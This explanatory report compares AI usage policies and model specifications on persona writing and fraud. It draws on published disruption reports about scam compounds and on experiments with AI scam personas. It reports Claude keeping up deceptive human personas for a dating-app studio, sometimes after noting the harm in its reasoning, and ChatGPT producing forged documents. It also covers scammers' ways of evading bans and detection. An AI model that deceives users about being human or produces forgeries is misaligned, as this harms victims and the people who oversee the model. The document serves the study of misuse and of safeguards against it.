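| Multi-level marketing | Bars it together with pyramid schemes | Bars both, with "other deceptive business models" | Names only pyramid schemes, as an example of exploitation |

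The 2023 rule on posing as human was broad. A recruiter who signed a model-written note to Maya was arguably presenting it as human-generated. The rule also covered using a model's output to convince someone that they were talking to a person, even if they were, so a dater who truthfully sent "I'm a real person, I promise" would have broken it if Claude had drafted the message. The 2024 revision fixed that problem with four words, but still prohibited presenting model-written text as human-written.

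That prohibition lasted until at least late April 2026, when ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) recorded it as still in force. The current policy no longer contains the phrase "presenting results as human-generated". It bars fake personas that mislead an audience about where content came from, and it exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". Sending text ghostwritten by Claude under one's own name now seems to be allowed, but a chatbot that poses as a human recruiter is not.

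The fraud rule became broader in the same period. A scam compound may use a model to translate between supervisors and workers or to allocate desks, which is easier to describe as facilitating a scam than as generating content for one. The current wording therefore covers a known scam operation's office work as well as the messages it sends to victims.

Multi-level marketing, in which sellers also earn money from the sales of people they recruit, is legal in many countries. Pyramid schemes, which pay people mainly for recruiting others, generally are not. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained why the company was loosening its ban on political writing, but mentioned neither multi-level marketing nor posing as human. A likely reason Anthropic dropped the multi-level marketing category is the current policy's principle that its rules "do not categorically prohibit" any industry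 or line of business. Anthropic appears to have applied the same principle to lending, replacing its 2024 ban on facilitating exploitative "payday loans, title loans" and similar credit with a ban on predatory lending.

The new wording is fairer to honest sellers but harder for a model to apply. A model can detect the words "multi-level marketing" in a request, but judging whether a scheme exploits its recruits would require information about where their income comes from and how many of them lose money. Task scammers make similar promises, so a seller's recruiting message may give little indication of which kind of scheme it promotes.

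### The Model Spec and hidden intent

OpenAI issued the newest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must be able to use good judgment when their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. The company therefore organised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Both values would apply to Maya or the dating match, who take no part in the conversation with the model.

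The revision also added a subsection called "consider context carefully", on how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what people intend. Memory could make some difference to persona writing, because a model that remembers writing to one lonely man as Emily and to another as Sofia has some of the evidence that an account reviewer would have. If each request comes from a new account or through the API without any history, the model has only the text of that request.

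In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version of the Model Spec similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. But he complained that many of the new examples have several reasons that would each settle the answer, so they teach the model little about difficult cases. Requests for ordinary persuasive writing are difficult because the considerations on each side depend on facts the model lacks.

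The basic method for resolving conflicts is a ranking of instructions. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave them five levels of authority:

1. Root rules are fixed, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
2. System rules come from OpenAI and can vary with the product or the user's age.
3. Developer instructions come from the business that builds on the model, usually through its system prompt.
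4. User instructions come from the person typing.
5. Guidelines are defaults, which context alone can override.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model should follow an instruction unless it conflicts with one from a higher level. OpenAI gives developers "broad latitude", partly because it expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose those users to competitors. A dating app can therefore ask for warm replies, and a game studio can ask for a dishonest character. Root rules, which rank highest, mostly prohibit contributing to catastrophes, causing direct physical harm, breaking the law or undermining the ranking of instructions.

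The Model Spec generally favours assuming good intentions when a request is unclear. A stated criminal purpose can be a reason to decline an otherwise acceptable request, but for ordinary tasks the possibility of misuse is not enough. OpenAI also accepts that in API applications the model has "no way of knowing" whether a separate end user exists, or what that person sees. The model may be writing to a person, drafting for one, or filling a database that nobody reads.

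One of the Spec's broad principles is that OpenAI's models should never facilitate human trafficking or forced labour. This could matter a good deal once a provider has identified a scam compound. Staff in many compounds work under coercion, so helping to organise their shifts or dormitories could contribute to a much graver wrong than the fraud. To apply the principle, the model would again need to know whose shifts it was organising.

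### Imagining everyone who sends the message

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, relies more on judgment than on ranked rules, though it also gives operators more trust than users by default. Claude should follow an operator's reasonable instructions without needing an explanation, somewhat as an employee would, but give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases. A recruiting company could ask for short, friendly notes without saying why, but it would need a very good explanation for asking Claude to write them as twelve recruiters who don't exist. Some instructions are so harmful that no explanation would justify following them.

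Claude usually can't verify what people say about themselves, so the constitution recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given context, and asking which response would be best as a policy for all of them. Here is roughly how that exercise works for the note to Maya.

1. Start with the message and everything around it. The user wants a short recruiting note for a customer-support job, and neither the conversation nor the system prompt contains anything suspicious.
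2. Imagine the senders. Most are probably agency recruiters, managers of small firms or people practising for a job in recruitment. A few want to reach targets for a task scam.
3. Consider what the answer does for each of them. It saves the honest senders some time. It gives the scammers a message that they could copy from a playbook or write themselves, though any victim they reach may lose a great deal.
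4. Choose one response for the whole group, because Claude can't give the scammers a different answer if it can't tell who they are. Writing the note seems best.
5. Repeat the exercise if the context changes. If the user adds that the company is invented and that applicants will have to pay a deposit, most of the honest senders disappear from the imagined group, and Claude should refuse.

The constitution gives a simple example of the last step. Claude should help someone who asks how to reset the password for an online bank account, but not someone who asks how to reset their grandmother's password in order to steal her money. The instructions might be identical, but the second user has said they intend to steal.

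Under the constitution, Claude should weigh factors including the probability of harm, its severity and reversibility, how many people it would affect, and how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available. This is close to the cost rule p × h × c > (1 − p) × b, but uses judgment instead of numbers. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, and carry out others even if most senders have bad intentions. The second case follows from the same arithmetic. If nine in ten senders are ill-intentioned and refusing each one prevents only a cent of harm, refusal is worthwhile only when it costs each honest user less than nine cents.

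Claude should also consider how responsible it would be for the harm, including whether it would be a distant cause or a direct contributor. This factor comes from the argument about complicity, and the cost rule doesn't include it. It gives Claude more reason to avoid running a chatbot that deceives a victim than to avoid drafting an opener that a person later misuses, even if both lead to the same loss.

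The exercise has two weaknesses here. First, Claude has no data on who sends recruiting notes. It bases its imagined group on its training and the context, so if it had learned to associate a certain style of English with scams, it might imagine far too many scammers. Second, the exercise starts from a single message, while the best evidence of a scam operation is often a sequence of messages. The constitution does suggest thinking about policies as a defence against users who split a harmful task into harmless pieces, which can work when the pieces appear in one conversation but not when a worker opens a new chat for each victim. Anthropic does not expect Claude to catch everything, and the constitution notes that the company and its operators have their own safeguards.

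### Judging the output

OpenAI has also changed how it trains models to handle doubtful requests. Older training taught a model to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer fully or refuse, so the outcome depended heavily on the user's apparent intent. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5, which judges the model's answer rather than the request. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in September 2025 the company changed the refusal style in the Model Spec to match.

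OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method. During training, each answer receives a score for safety and a score for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two:

reward = safety × helpfulness

An unsafe answer receives little or no reward, however useful it is. Safe answers receive more reward the more helpful they are, and an answer can be helpful by explaining a limit and offering an alternative. A model can therefore give general information on a risky subject and omit the details that would enable harm, without first determining whether the user is a student or a criminal.

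This method works well for persona writing when one part of the text is harmful, like the false licence in the investment adviser's profile. It helps much less with the note to Maya. Suppose safety and helpfulness are each scored from 0 to 1. Judged on its text alone, the note scores 1 for safety whether an agency or a scammer asked for it, so the reward equals its helpfulness score. Training then favours the clearest and most appealing note, and the model could not make it useful only to honest recruiters by removing a detail.

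The same is true of the baking reply. For messages like these, the model must still judge intent from whatever context it has.

### The two messages under both documents

A model following either the Model Spec or the constitution should write the note to Maya and the reply about baking when the requests come with no other context. It need not demand proof that the logistics company exists, since honest users would find this tiresome and a scammer could easily invent an answer.

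Both documents call for a refusal when the user states a fraudulent purpose. Other context can also change the result. A user who asks for the same recruiting note under ten different names may be preparing a template for ten real colleagues. The model could reasonably ask who will send the notes, and it might leave the name blank. But if earlier messages show that the ten names share one phone and one invented biography, the model has little reason to ask.

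The documents differ more in their reasoning than in their result. Under the Model Spec, a recruiting product's instructions have authority unless a higher rule overrides them, so the model needs to find such a rule to justify refusing. Under the constitution, Claude would also ask whether a conscientious professional would do the task. The standards listed there include not harming or deceiving third parties for a client, which makes Maya's interests relevant even though she is neither the operator nor the user.

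The constitution's honesty rules mainly concern Claude's own sincere statements. Persuasive writing and role-play do not count as lying, so Claude could invent the story about the bread without breaking those rules. The standard on third parties still gives Claude a reason to ask the user for a true anecdote instead. Claude should resist inventing a career in finance more strongly, particularly if the conversation had turned to money.

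Usage policies can add duties that do not depend on fraud. Suppose a recruiting product asks Claude to rank two hundred profiles and then write to the top forty. Anthropic treats ranking job candidates as a high-risk use, so a qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the candidates must be told that AI was involved. Drafting a message to a candidate is a separate task that involves no decision about that person.

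### A companion told to deny being an AI

The operator of a companion app might write a system prompt that describes a warm, flirtatious woman named Lena who lives in Lisbon. In the prompt, the operator tells the model that Lena is human and must say so if anyone asks.

Under Claude's constitution, an operator can give Claude a persona with its own name, personality and life story, and Claude need not point out in every conversation that the story is invented. However, an operator can't instruct Claude to deceive users into thinking that they are talking with a human, and Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. If a user writes, after several weeks, "Please tell me honestly, are you a real person?", Claude should say that it is an AI.

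The word "sincerely" matters because some users know that Lena is software. If a user sets up a story in which a detective accuses Lena of being a robot, her denial is part of the story and deceives nobody. The hard cases involve users who began with a game but have become attached and started to wonder whether she is real. Claude then has to judge from a few words whether the user is still playing. When in doubt, it should probably answer truthfully, because spoiling a scene does less harm than a denial that could leave someone believing in a person who doesn't exist.

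Anthropic's usage policy also applies to the operator. Every consumer-facing chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface, although it need not name Claude. If Lena's app has no such notice, the operator has broken the rule before any user asks. An operator might put "AI characters" in the interface and keep the false instruction in the system prompt. That could satisfy the disclosure rule and might qualify as clearly disclosed fiction, but Lena's denial could still deceive a user who had overlooked or forgotten the notice. The constitution's rule protects that user because it depends on what the user asks, regardless of any notice in the interface.

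Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the claim about Lena is a developer instruction, which a model should obey unless it conflicts with a root or system rule. A sincere denial used to keep someone emotionally dependent could conflict with OpenAI's commitment not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. A denial that breaks a disclosure law could also conflict with root rules, which require the model to avoid contributing to violations of the law. OpenAI's usage policy bars deceit by anyone using its services, so the company could act directly against the developer even if the model had followed the system prompt.

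If the chatbot that posed as a receptionist in Cambodia had answered truthfully, a man who asked whether she was real could have learned that he was talking to software before he moved to Telegram, where the workers could truthfully call themselves human. But a rule about AI disclosure addresses only one of the false beliefs a romance scam depends on, and the belief that the partner is sincere may do more damage.

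### From the documents to the models

In a March 2026 post on how it writes the Model Spec, OpenAI called the document "a target for where we want model behavior to go". The 2025 version acknowledged that OpenAI's production models did not yet fully reflect it. A model could have a clear rule against denying that it is an AI and still break it in some conversations, and only tests can measure how often.

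It is just as hard to tell from the usage policies how providers enforce them. Anthropic says it may warn customers or limit, suspend or terminate their access when it suspects a violation, but its policy doesn't set a level of suspicion that would require it to act. It also notes that a block by one of its real-time safeguards doesn't by itself mean the customer broke the rules, so violations couldn't be measured by counting blocked messages. Two providers with identical policies could ban very different numbers of scam operators, depending on how many accounts they review and how much evidence they require before a ban.

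## What published disruption reports show

Providers rarely say how often they enforce their usage policies, but some publish accounts of misuse they found and shut down. These disruption reports are the best public evidence of what scam operations ask models to write. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), the company had disrupted and described more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams, hacking groups and political influence campaigns.

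Four details of each case matter for deciding when a model should refuse: what the operation asked the model to do, how much a single exchange revealed, what exposed the operation, and how the provider responded.

### Romance, dating and professional personas

The real case closest to the fictional Lena is GTG-15001, Anthropic's label for a China-based app studio. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. Messages used up a quota that users refilled with coins bought in the app, so the studio could make money from the conversation itself, without a fake investment.

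The personas sent roughly 169,000 messages a day. Someone who typed one message a minute for twelve hours would produce 720, so sending that many would take about 235 people. The scam division in Myanmar that Gressel and colleagues reconstructed had about 260 junior staff.

About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio hired as gig workers to make live video calls and follow users back on social media. A cautious dater might rely on these checks to rule out a bot. For written replies, the workers tapped one of three suggestions from another company's small model.

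Anthropic found that the system prompt read like that of an ordinary role-play or companion product, and that neither the charges nor the deception was visible in any exchange. But the prompt also instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. These instructions were a warning sign but did not prove fraud, because an app whose users know they are talking to software might also keep its characters in role. Claude's constitution would still have required a truthful answer to any user who sincerely asked whether they were talking to an AI.

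Claude stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. Anthropic does not say how many of those users had asked whether their match was real. In a few exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied as the persona. In some of these, users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to the studio either. Much of the evidence of fraud came from the software around the chats. Developer documents described part of the interface that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app. The studio's servers generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. The studio used Claude for programming as well as conversation, which may be how Anthropic saw this material. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, including those of its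 employees, and shared its findings with Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

Some customers of AI companies supply tools to scammers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered several companies' models for romance scams. It advertised Claude as its "high EQ model", meaning one that was good with emotions. In one exchange, a user asked the bot for a compliment to send to a potential victim. An honest dater might want the same compliment, so the text alone would not show that it came from a service for scammers. The bot's advertising did show this, and an independent researcher gave Anthropic the lead. The case study mentions no ban or other response specific to the bot.

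The Cambodian operation with the flirtatious receptionist, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", combined a romance scam with a task scam. It was organised like a sales team that contacts strangers, with departments called Lead Generation, Reception Team and Supervisor Team. ChatGPT wrote adverts for a fictitious dating and escort club, and the operation aimed them at Indonesian men through keywords such as "golf" and "yachts". The receptionist chatbot gave the men a tracked link with a promo code. On Telegram, "mentors" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for a series of tasks.

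The Date Bait scammers gave each target a "kill" value, their term for the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. Honest marketers also write adverts, track links and hand customers from one department to another, but they don't assign such values. One staff report containing them would have given a model enough reason to refuse. OpenAI says the scammers' own inputs were its main source of evidence, but does not say how it found Date Bait.

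An earlier Cambodian network, which OpenAI described in February 2025, used ChatGPT for romance-baiting, mostly to translate chats between Chinese and either Japanese or English. The network also used it to write public replies to strangers' social media posts, under profile pictures of young women. The targets were typically men over 40, often in medical jobs, and their posts were often about golf. Some requests included a long biography to keep the persona consistent, which usually mentioned that the woman dabbled in online investment.

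The messages explaining why a victim could not withdraw his profits were much stronger evidence of fraud than a hobby in a biography, which is weak evidence, or a reply about golf, which is none. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared what it knew with other companies. Meta then concluded that the activity appeared to come from a newly established scam compound.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network found through a lead from WhatsApp and probably based in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. Its staff ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time and often combined them. For example, they would use a dating persona to win someone's trust and then introduce cryptocurrency or gold trading. They asked ChatGPT for personas, messages, translations and internal announcements. They also produced images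 of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations, which would look suspicious in any single exchange. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared information with the authorities and industry partners, and took steps to make it harder for the network to return.

Fraudsters can also pose as trusted professionals. In an operation OpenAI called "False Witness", scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. They invented at least six law firms and impersonated some real attorneys. They most often asked ChatGPT to translate messages with targets, sometimes into "American English" or the style of a lawyer. There was much stronger evidence of fraud outside ChatGPT, as the firms had no state bar licences and their street addresses did not appear to exist. The FBI and at least one impersonated firm issued public warnings, and OpenAI banned the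 accounts.

### Recruiters and job offers

The task scam in OpenAI's February 2025 report used two main personas. A "recruiter" advertised well-paid remote work, and a "mentor" then contacted people and taught them the job. The mentor generated more of the activity, which fits the pattern that the trust stage needs the most writing. The supposed job was to post five-star reviews for luxury brands, whose websites the scammers had imitated. The mentor called the eventual payment an "activation fee".

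The scammers mainly asked ChatGPT to translate short messages between Urdu and English. Until the fee came up, many of the messages would have looked like a manager explaining a dull job to a new worker, although paying for favourable reviews is itself deceptive. OpenAI investigated after a tip from Meta and banned the accounts.

OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes another case, in which a task-scam network texted a job offer to apparently random UK phone numbers. By luck, one of them belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The network offered more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok, over 500 times what some online sellers charged, which was less than $10 for a thousand. A model could have detected that discrepancy without any information about the sender.

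Most of the network's requests contained no such clue. The scammers alternated between translating a message into Chinese and translating the answer back into English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German or Haitian Creole. The early messages on WhatsApp and Telegram did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. They were routine greetings that suited every target, so the scammers could presumably reuse them. This supports the substitution argument for short openers, but the heavy use of translation suggests that scammers find a model harder to replace for that task. OpenAI linked the conversations partly through the recurring names of a few supposed employers, and banned the accounts.

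A later Cambodian network also texted an OpenAI investigator by chance, which led to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen people appeared to be discussing investments. According to OpenAI, the scammers had written every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. Someone trying to understand a real group chat could have submitted the same kind of text for translation. The investigator could identify the fraud because the invented conversation was appearing on WhatsApp.

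Some employment fraud involves fake applicants rather than fake recruiters. OpenAI described people using ChatGPT to write CVs and cover letters for invented job-seekers, create other personas to give them references, and answer interview questions. The activity resembled schemes in which North Korea places IT workers at Western companies to raise money. Some of the people behind the accounts seem to have been hired, since they later used ChatGPT for programming and messages to colleagues. They also asked it for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls or logged in from the wrong country.

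OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, followed up on this case. By then, the main operators had scripts that produced a tailored CV for each job advert, and apparent contractors helped to fill in the applications. Honest job seekers very often ask for tailored CVs, but they rarely have reason to write messages like the contractors', which asked the main operators about pay and the personas they were to use. OpenAI notes that building AI into every step probably made the operators more efficient but also exposed more of their work.

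Anthropic found similar North Korean accounts through public reporting and information from private partners. Front-end development, which means building the visible part of websites, made up 61% of their activity, and other programming made up 26%. So at least 87% of their activity was work that any honest programmer might request.

Anthropic also stopped one group before it had made any requests, so there was nothing for the AI to refuse. The group belonged to a North Korean campaign that sends software developers fake job offers and coding tests containing malware. On 22 October 2024, it created four accounts using internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already linked to the campaign. Automated checks banned two accounts before either had sent a prompt, and the group abandoned the other two. The campaign continued, and outside researchers have since counted more than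 140 victims.

The Poipet network's job adverts posed a different danger, because they may have drawn people into forced labour. OpenAI found that the network's staff had used ChatGPT to create social media adverts for "chatter" jobs in the city, with flights, accommodation, meals, visas and work permits included. An honest hotel or cruise line might offer the same package. But the network also kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish what had happened to any particular worker. Checking whether the job existed would not have protected applicants, because the network was in fact hiring chatters.

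### Software sold to scam centres

Some scam workers use AI models through other software and never open an account with the model's provider. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that researches illicit networks, worked with the Associated Press to study two sets of AI-powered tools by interviewing scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and analysing the tools' source code. One of the tools, KT Smart Translation, combines four translation services based on language models and covers more than 100 languages. It also included a role-play chatbot, powered by OpenAI's GPT-4, which users could supply with knowledge of a particular industry. C4ADS thinks this may have helped poorly educated workers pose as technical experts.

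The other product, the 007TG suite, lets users manage conversations on 15 messaging platforms, send automatic replies, and pass targets between workers. One of its components uses more than 20 American, Chinese and French models to report on employees' behaviour and track changes in the emotional tone of targets' replies. C4ADS believes bosses probably used it to check whether scammers were meeting their quotas.

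Honest companies also buy translation and customer-management software. C4ADS inferred that the sellers were probably seeking criminal customers, citing their heavy marketing on Telegram, their use of cryptocurrency payment systems popular with organised crime, and features for hiding a user's identity. None of this would appear in a single sentence that a model translates for KT. The model's provider might see only a busy translation company, with fraudsters and any honest customers mixed in one account. Cutting off the seller could disrupt many scam operations at once, but it can fairly easily replace one model when its product already connects to 20.

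### What the operations asked for and what gave them away

The table leaves out the North Korean accounts that Anthropic banned before they sent a prompt. It combines the other fake applicants into one row.

| Case | Main requests | Outside lead or evidence | Suspicious without other context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-15001 | Persona chat, app development | None named | Instruction never to disclose automation |
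| Telegram romance bot | Emotionally sensitive replies | Independent researcher, the bot's advertising | Requests that mention a victim |
| Date Bait | Adverts, persona chat, translation, office work | None named | "Kill" values, invented fees |
| Romance-baiting network | Translation | Meta's later investigation | Excuses for blocked withdrawals |
| Poipet network | Personas, translation, office work | WhatsApp | Forged documents, records of workers' debts |
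| False Witness | Translation | Public warnings, missing bar licences | Fake bar membership card |
| 2025 task scam | Translation | Meta | "Activation fee" |
| Wrong Number | Translation | Text to an investigator | Absurdly high pay |
| Fake job applicants | CVs, interview answers, programming | Public reporting, private partners | Cover stories for an employer |

Translation was the most common use in four of the nine rows and a substantial use in two others, although OpenAI gives no percentages. Polishing and office work also appear repeatedly. Some workers at one scam centre, probably in Myanmar, asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for online scams.

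Even when a message is plainly fraudulent, the person asking for help with it may not be a scammer. A user who asks for a translation of a message demanding a fee to release their earnings may be a scam worker, but may also be the target or the target's daughter. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. A model that refused to translate every suspicious message could withhold help from more victims than fraudsters. It would be better to translate the message and add a warning, which might save a victim's money, though a scammer would delete it. A request to write a new demand for payment is different because a target has little use for one.

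Outside information played a large part in the discoveries. In four rows, a provider credits another company, a researcher or public reporting with leading it to at least some of the accounts, and in a fifth, the scammers texted an investigator. Much of the remaining evidence came from what the operators themselves wrote, especially when they used a model for internal business. A system prompt was important only in GTG-15001, where it looked mostly ordinary.

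None of these accounts cites a refusal or a blocked request as what prompted the investigation. But Anthropic began one biology investigation after a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a virus more transmissible. That request was unusual enough to attract attention, whereas a note like the one to Maya would go unnoticed among thousands of honest ones.

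### What a refusal could have stopped

OpenAI's models generated a fake New York bar membership card for False Witness. Refusals could have blocked that card, the Poipet network's forged passports and legal notices, and the task scammers' demands for activation fees. These failures to refuse are worth fixing because few honest users need such things, and those who do can usually accept a version marked as a sample. But the operations used forgeries to support conversations already under way. Without the bar card, a False Witness scammer could still have written like a lawyer, and might have made a card with ordinary image software.

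GTG-15001 depended more directly on the model's co-operation. If Claude had told the truth whenever a user sincerely asked whether their match was human, some of the 25,000 people would have learned that it was software. The studio was running too many conversations to easily write the false answers by hand. Users who never asked would still not have known, so Claude's refusal to lie would have damaged the business but might not have ended it.

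Only a ban could have made much difference to most of the other work, including the replies about golf, the translations of small talk, the tailored CVs and the staff schedules. A model that refused such requests on sight would also refuse many honest people.

Disruption reports rarely show what a fraudster does after a refusal, but they contain some evidence from other kinds of misuse. A user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked for help editing status reports, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. In Anthropic's biology case, a platform that resold access to Claude automatically sent sensitive requests to a competitor's more permissive model. For these customers, the share of harm that a refusal prevents (c in the cost rule)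 may have been close to zero. But both groups were well organised, and a lone romance scammer might give up sooner.

Banned users also try to return, and some succeed. The operator of that biology platform regained access within days. The managers of a Philippine political influence campaign tried several times to return after OpenAI banned them, and large scam centres often start again with slightly different behaviour. One Cambodian operation told ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text, apparently because people had begun to treat them as a sign of AI writing. When WhatsApp banned another operation's investment groups, the operation told its targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups.

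Even a temporary interruption can be valuable. At GTG-15001's rate, three days offline would have prevented about half a million messages if the studio had no other model ready. Sharing information can lengthen the interruption because the operation then also has to replace its messaging accounts, apps and other models.

### The limits of disruption reports

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. Large compounds and unusual software are therefore likely to appear more often than a man with one false dating profile. Changes from one report to the next are also not evidence of a trend. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) contains two influence campaigns and no scams, but the Poipet case followed less than two months later.

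The way providers find cases also biases the published sample. The Date Bait operation left "kill" values and an occupation of "scammer" in its requests. A more careful operation might use a model only to translate friendly messages and keep its accounts in a spreadsheet, and OpenAI might never notice it. The published cases could make scammers seem more careless, and account reviews more reliable, than they are. Tips from Meta and WhatsApp probably also skew the sample towards operations that use those companies' services.

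None of the reports states how many recruiting notes or dating replies a model wrote, how many of those were for fraudsters, or how many honest accounts a provider suspended by mistake. OpenAI comes closest in its October 2025 report, where it says people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month and estimates that this is up to three times as often as people use it for scams. Those figures imply at least several hundred thousand uses for scams a month. But OpenAI does not explain how it counted them, and the figure covers every kind of scam, so it cannot be used as p, the base rate, for the note to Maya.

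The evidence on losses is weaker still. OpenAI says that Date Bait was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and that the scammers' messages suggested income of thousands of dollars a day. It could not verify the scammers' claims, and workers may exaggerate when reporting to a supervisor. OpenAI also converts one demand for 20.5 million rupiah to $12,000, but it was worth roughly $1,200 at early-2026 exchange rates. For the Poipet network, OpenAI found references to individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but could not confirm those losses either. Many attempts also failed. Some of the romance-baiting network's conversations ended with the target calling it a scam, and OpenAI thought that the 2025 task scam probably persuaded only a small proportion of the people it contacted.

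Each provider also sees only the part of an operation that passes through its models. For GTG-15001, Anthropic could count Claude's messages, but another company's model suggested replies to the gig workers and a third model edited the profile pictures. OpenAI could see Wrong Number's translations but not most of its greetings. It places much of the activity it finds in a "gray zone", where the same request could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Some of that context may be in a competitor's records.

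## Experiments on scam personas, refusals and content filters

In an experiment, unlike in a disruption report, researchers choose the requests and can count every answer. Experiments on scams have measured how well model-written text persuades people, how often models refuse to write it, how often an AI persona admits to being an AI, and how often content filters flag the conversation.

Many refusal tests use prompts that state a criminal purpose. A model that refuses all of those may still write the note to Maya for a task scammer, and only prompts that look harmless can test for that.

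### Insiders' accounts of AI in scam compounds

Gressel and colleagues combined interviews, a trial with volunteers and tests of safeguards. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed 145 insiders. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The 87% estimate for contact and trust work in one division comes from these interviews. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described the hand-off from junior to senior staff.

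From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in that period reported daily use of ChatGPT. Thirty mentioned instructions to connect through a VPN, which hides a user's location, and insiders said managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Beyond routine help with writing, fewer than 35% described attempts to automate the work, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody described a model handling the whole trust stage alone. Insiders said the main obstacle to automation was that trafficked workers still cost less than API access.

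The researchers found these people through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so "34 out of 34" doesn't mean every scam worker uses ChatGPT. But their accounts agree with OpenAI's disruption reports. Three former forced labourers also told Reuters that they had used ChatGPT for translation, role-play and answering victims' questions (*We set out to craft a phishing scam*, republished by Carrier Management, 2025).

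### A week with a hidden AI partner

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could carry out the trust-building stage of a scam itself. They recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers thought both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

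Both partners followed an agenda based on scam playbooks, although the conversations were platonic. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the AI partner's messages, while GPT-4o summarised earlier conversations and took over during outages. Other software delayed the replies and made them look more like casual texting. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

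The AI partner's request succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partner's with 18%. The volunteers also rated the AI partner higher on overall trust (p = 0.007), emotional trust (p = 0.004) and connection (p = 0.020). Its lead on reliability and trust online was not statistically significant. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI partner. A few became suspicious. One, who later wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," had asked whether the partner was using AI to answer but accepted an excuse about typing between work projects.

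The gap in app installations is less certain than the percentages suggest, because only ten people installed the AI partner's app and four installed the human partner's. Everyone received both requests, so the comparison depends on how many people agreed to one and not the other. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI partner's, an exact test for paired data gives p = 0.03. If even one of the four did not, the result is not significant at the usual 5% level, and if none did, p is 0.18.

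The two requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle app, while the AI partner recommended a productivity app that its persona had mentioned two days earlier as a project it was helping a friend with. Some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app, or found the request more natural after the earlier mention.

Several other features of the trial limit what it can say about fraud:

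- The volunteers had to chat every day, so the trial can't show how many would have ignored the first message or lost interest.
- Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave volunteers a reason to trust them that a stranger's target would not have.
- Installing a free app is a much smaller risk than sending savings to an investment platform.
- The human partners had far less practice than a scam worker with months of experience, so the AI may have beaten a weak opponent.

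Even so, the trial is good evidence that a model from early 2025 could pass as a friend for a week with adults who were comfortable in English and mostly had degrees. The app studio that Anthropic labelled GTG-15001 later ran AI personas on a far larger scale. For a provider deciding what to refuse, the trial matters mainly for estimating c, the share of harm that a refusal prevents. If a model builds trust at least as well as a human worker, refusing to play the persona deprives a scammer of more than a way to save typing. The experiment doesn't show how much more, because nobody in it lost any money.

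### Phishing emails and the people who clicked

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or revealing private information. They are shorter and easier to test than romance scams, so researchers have better data on how well they work.

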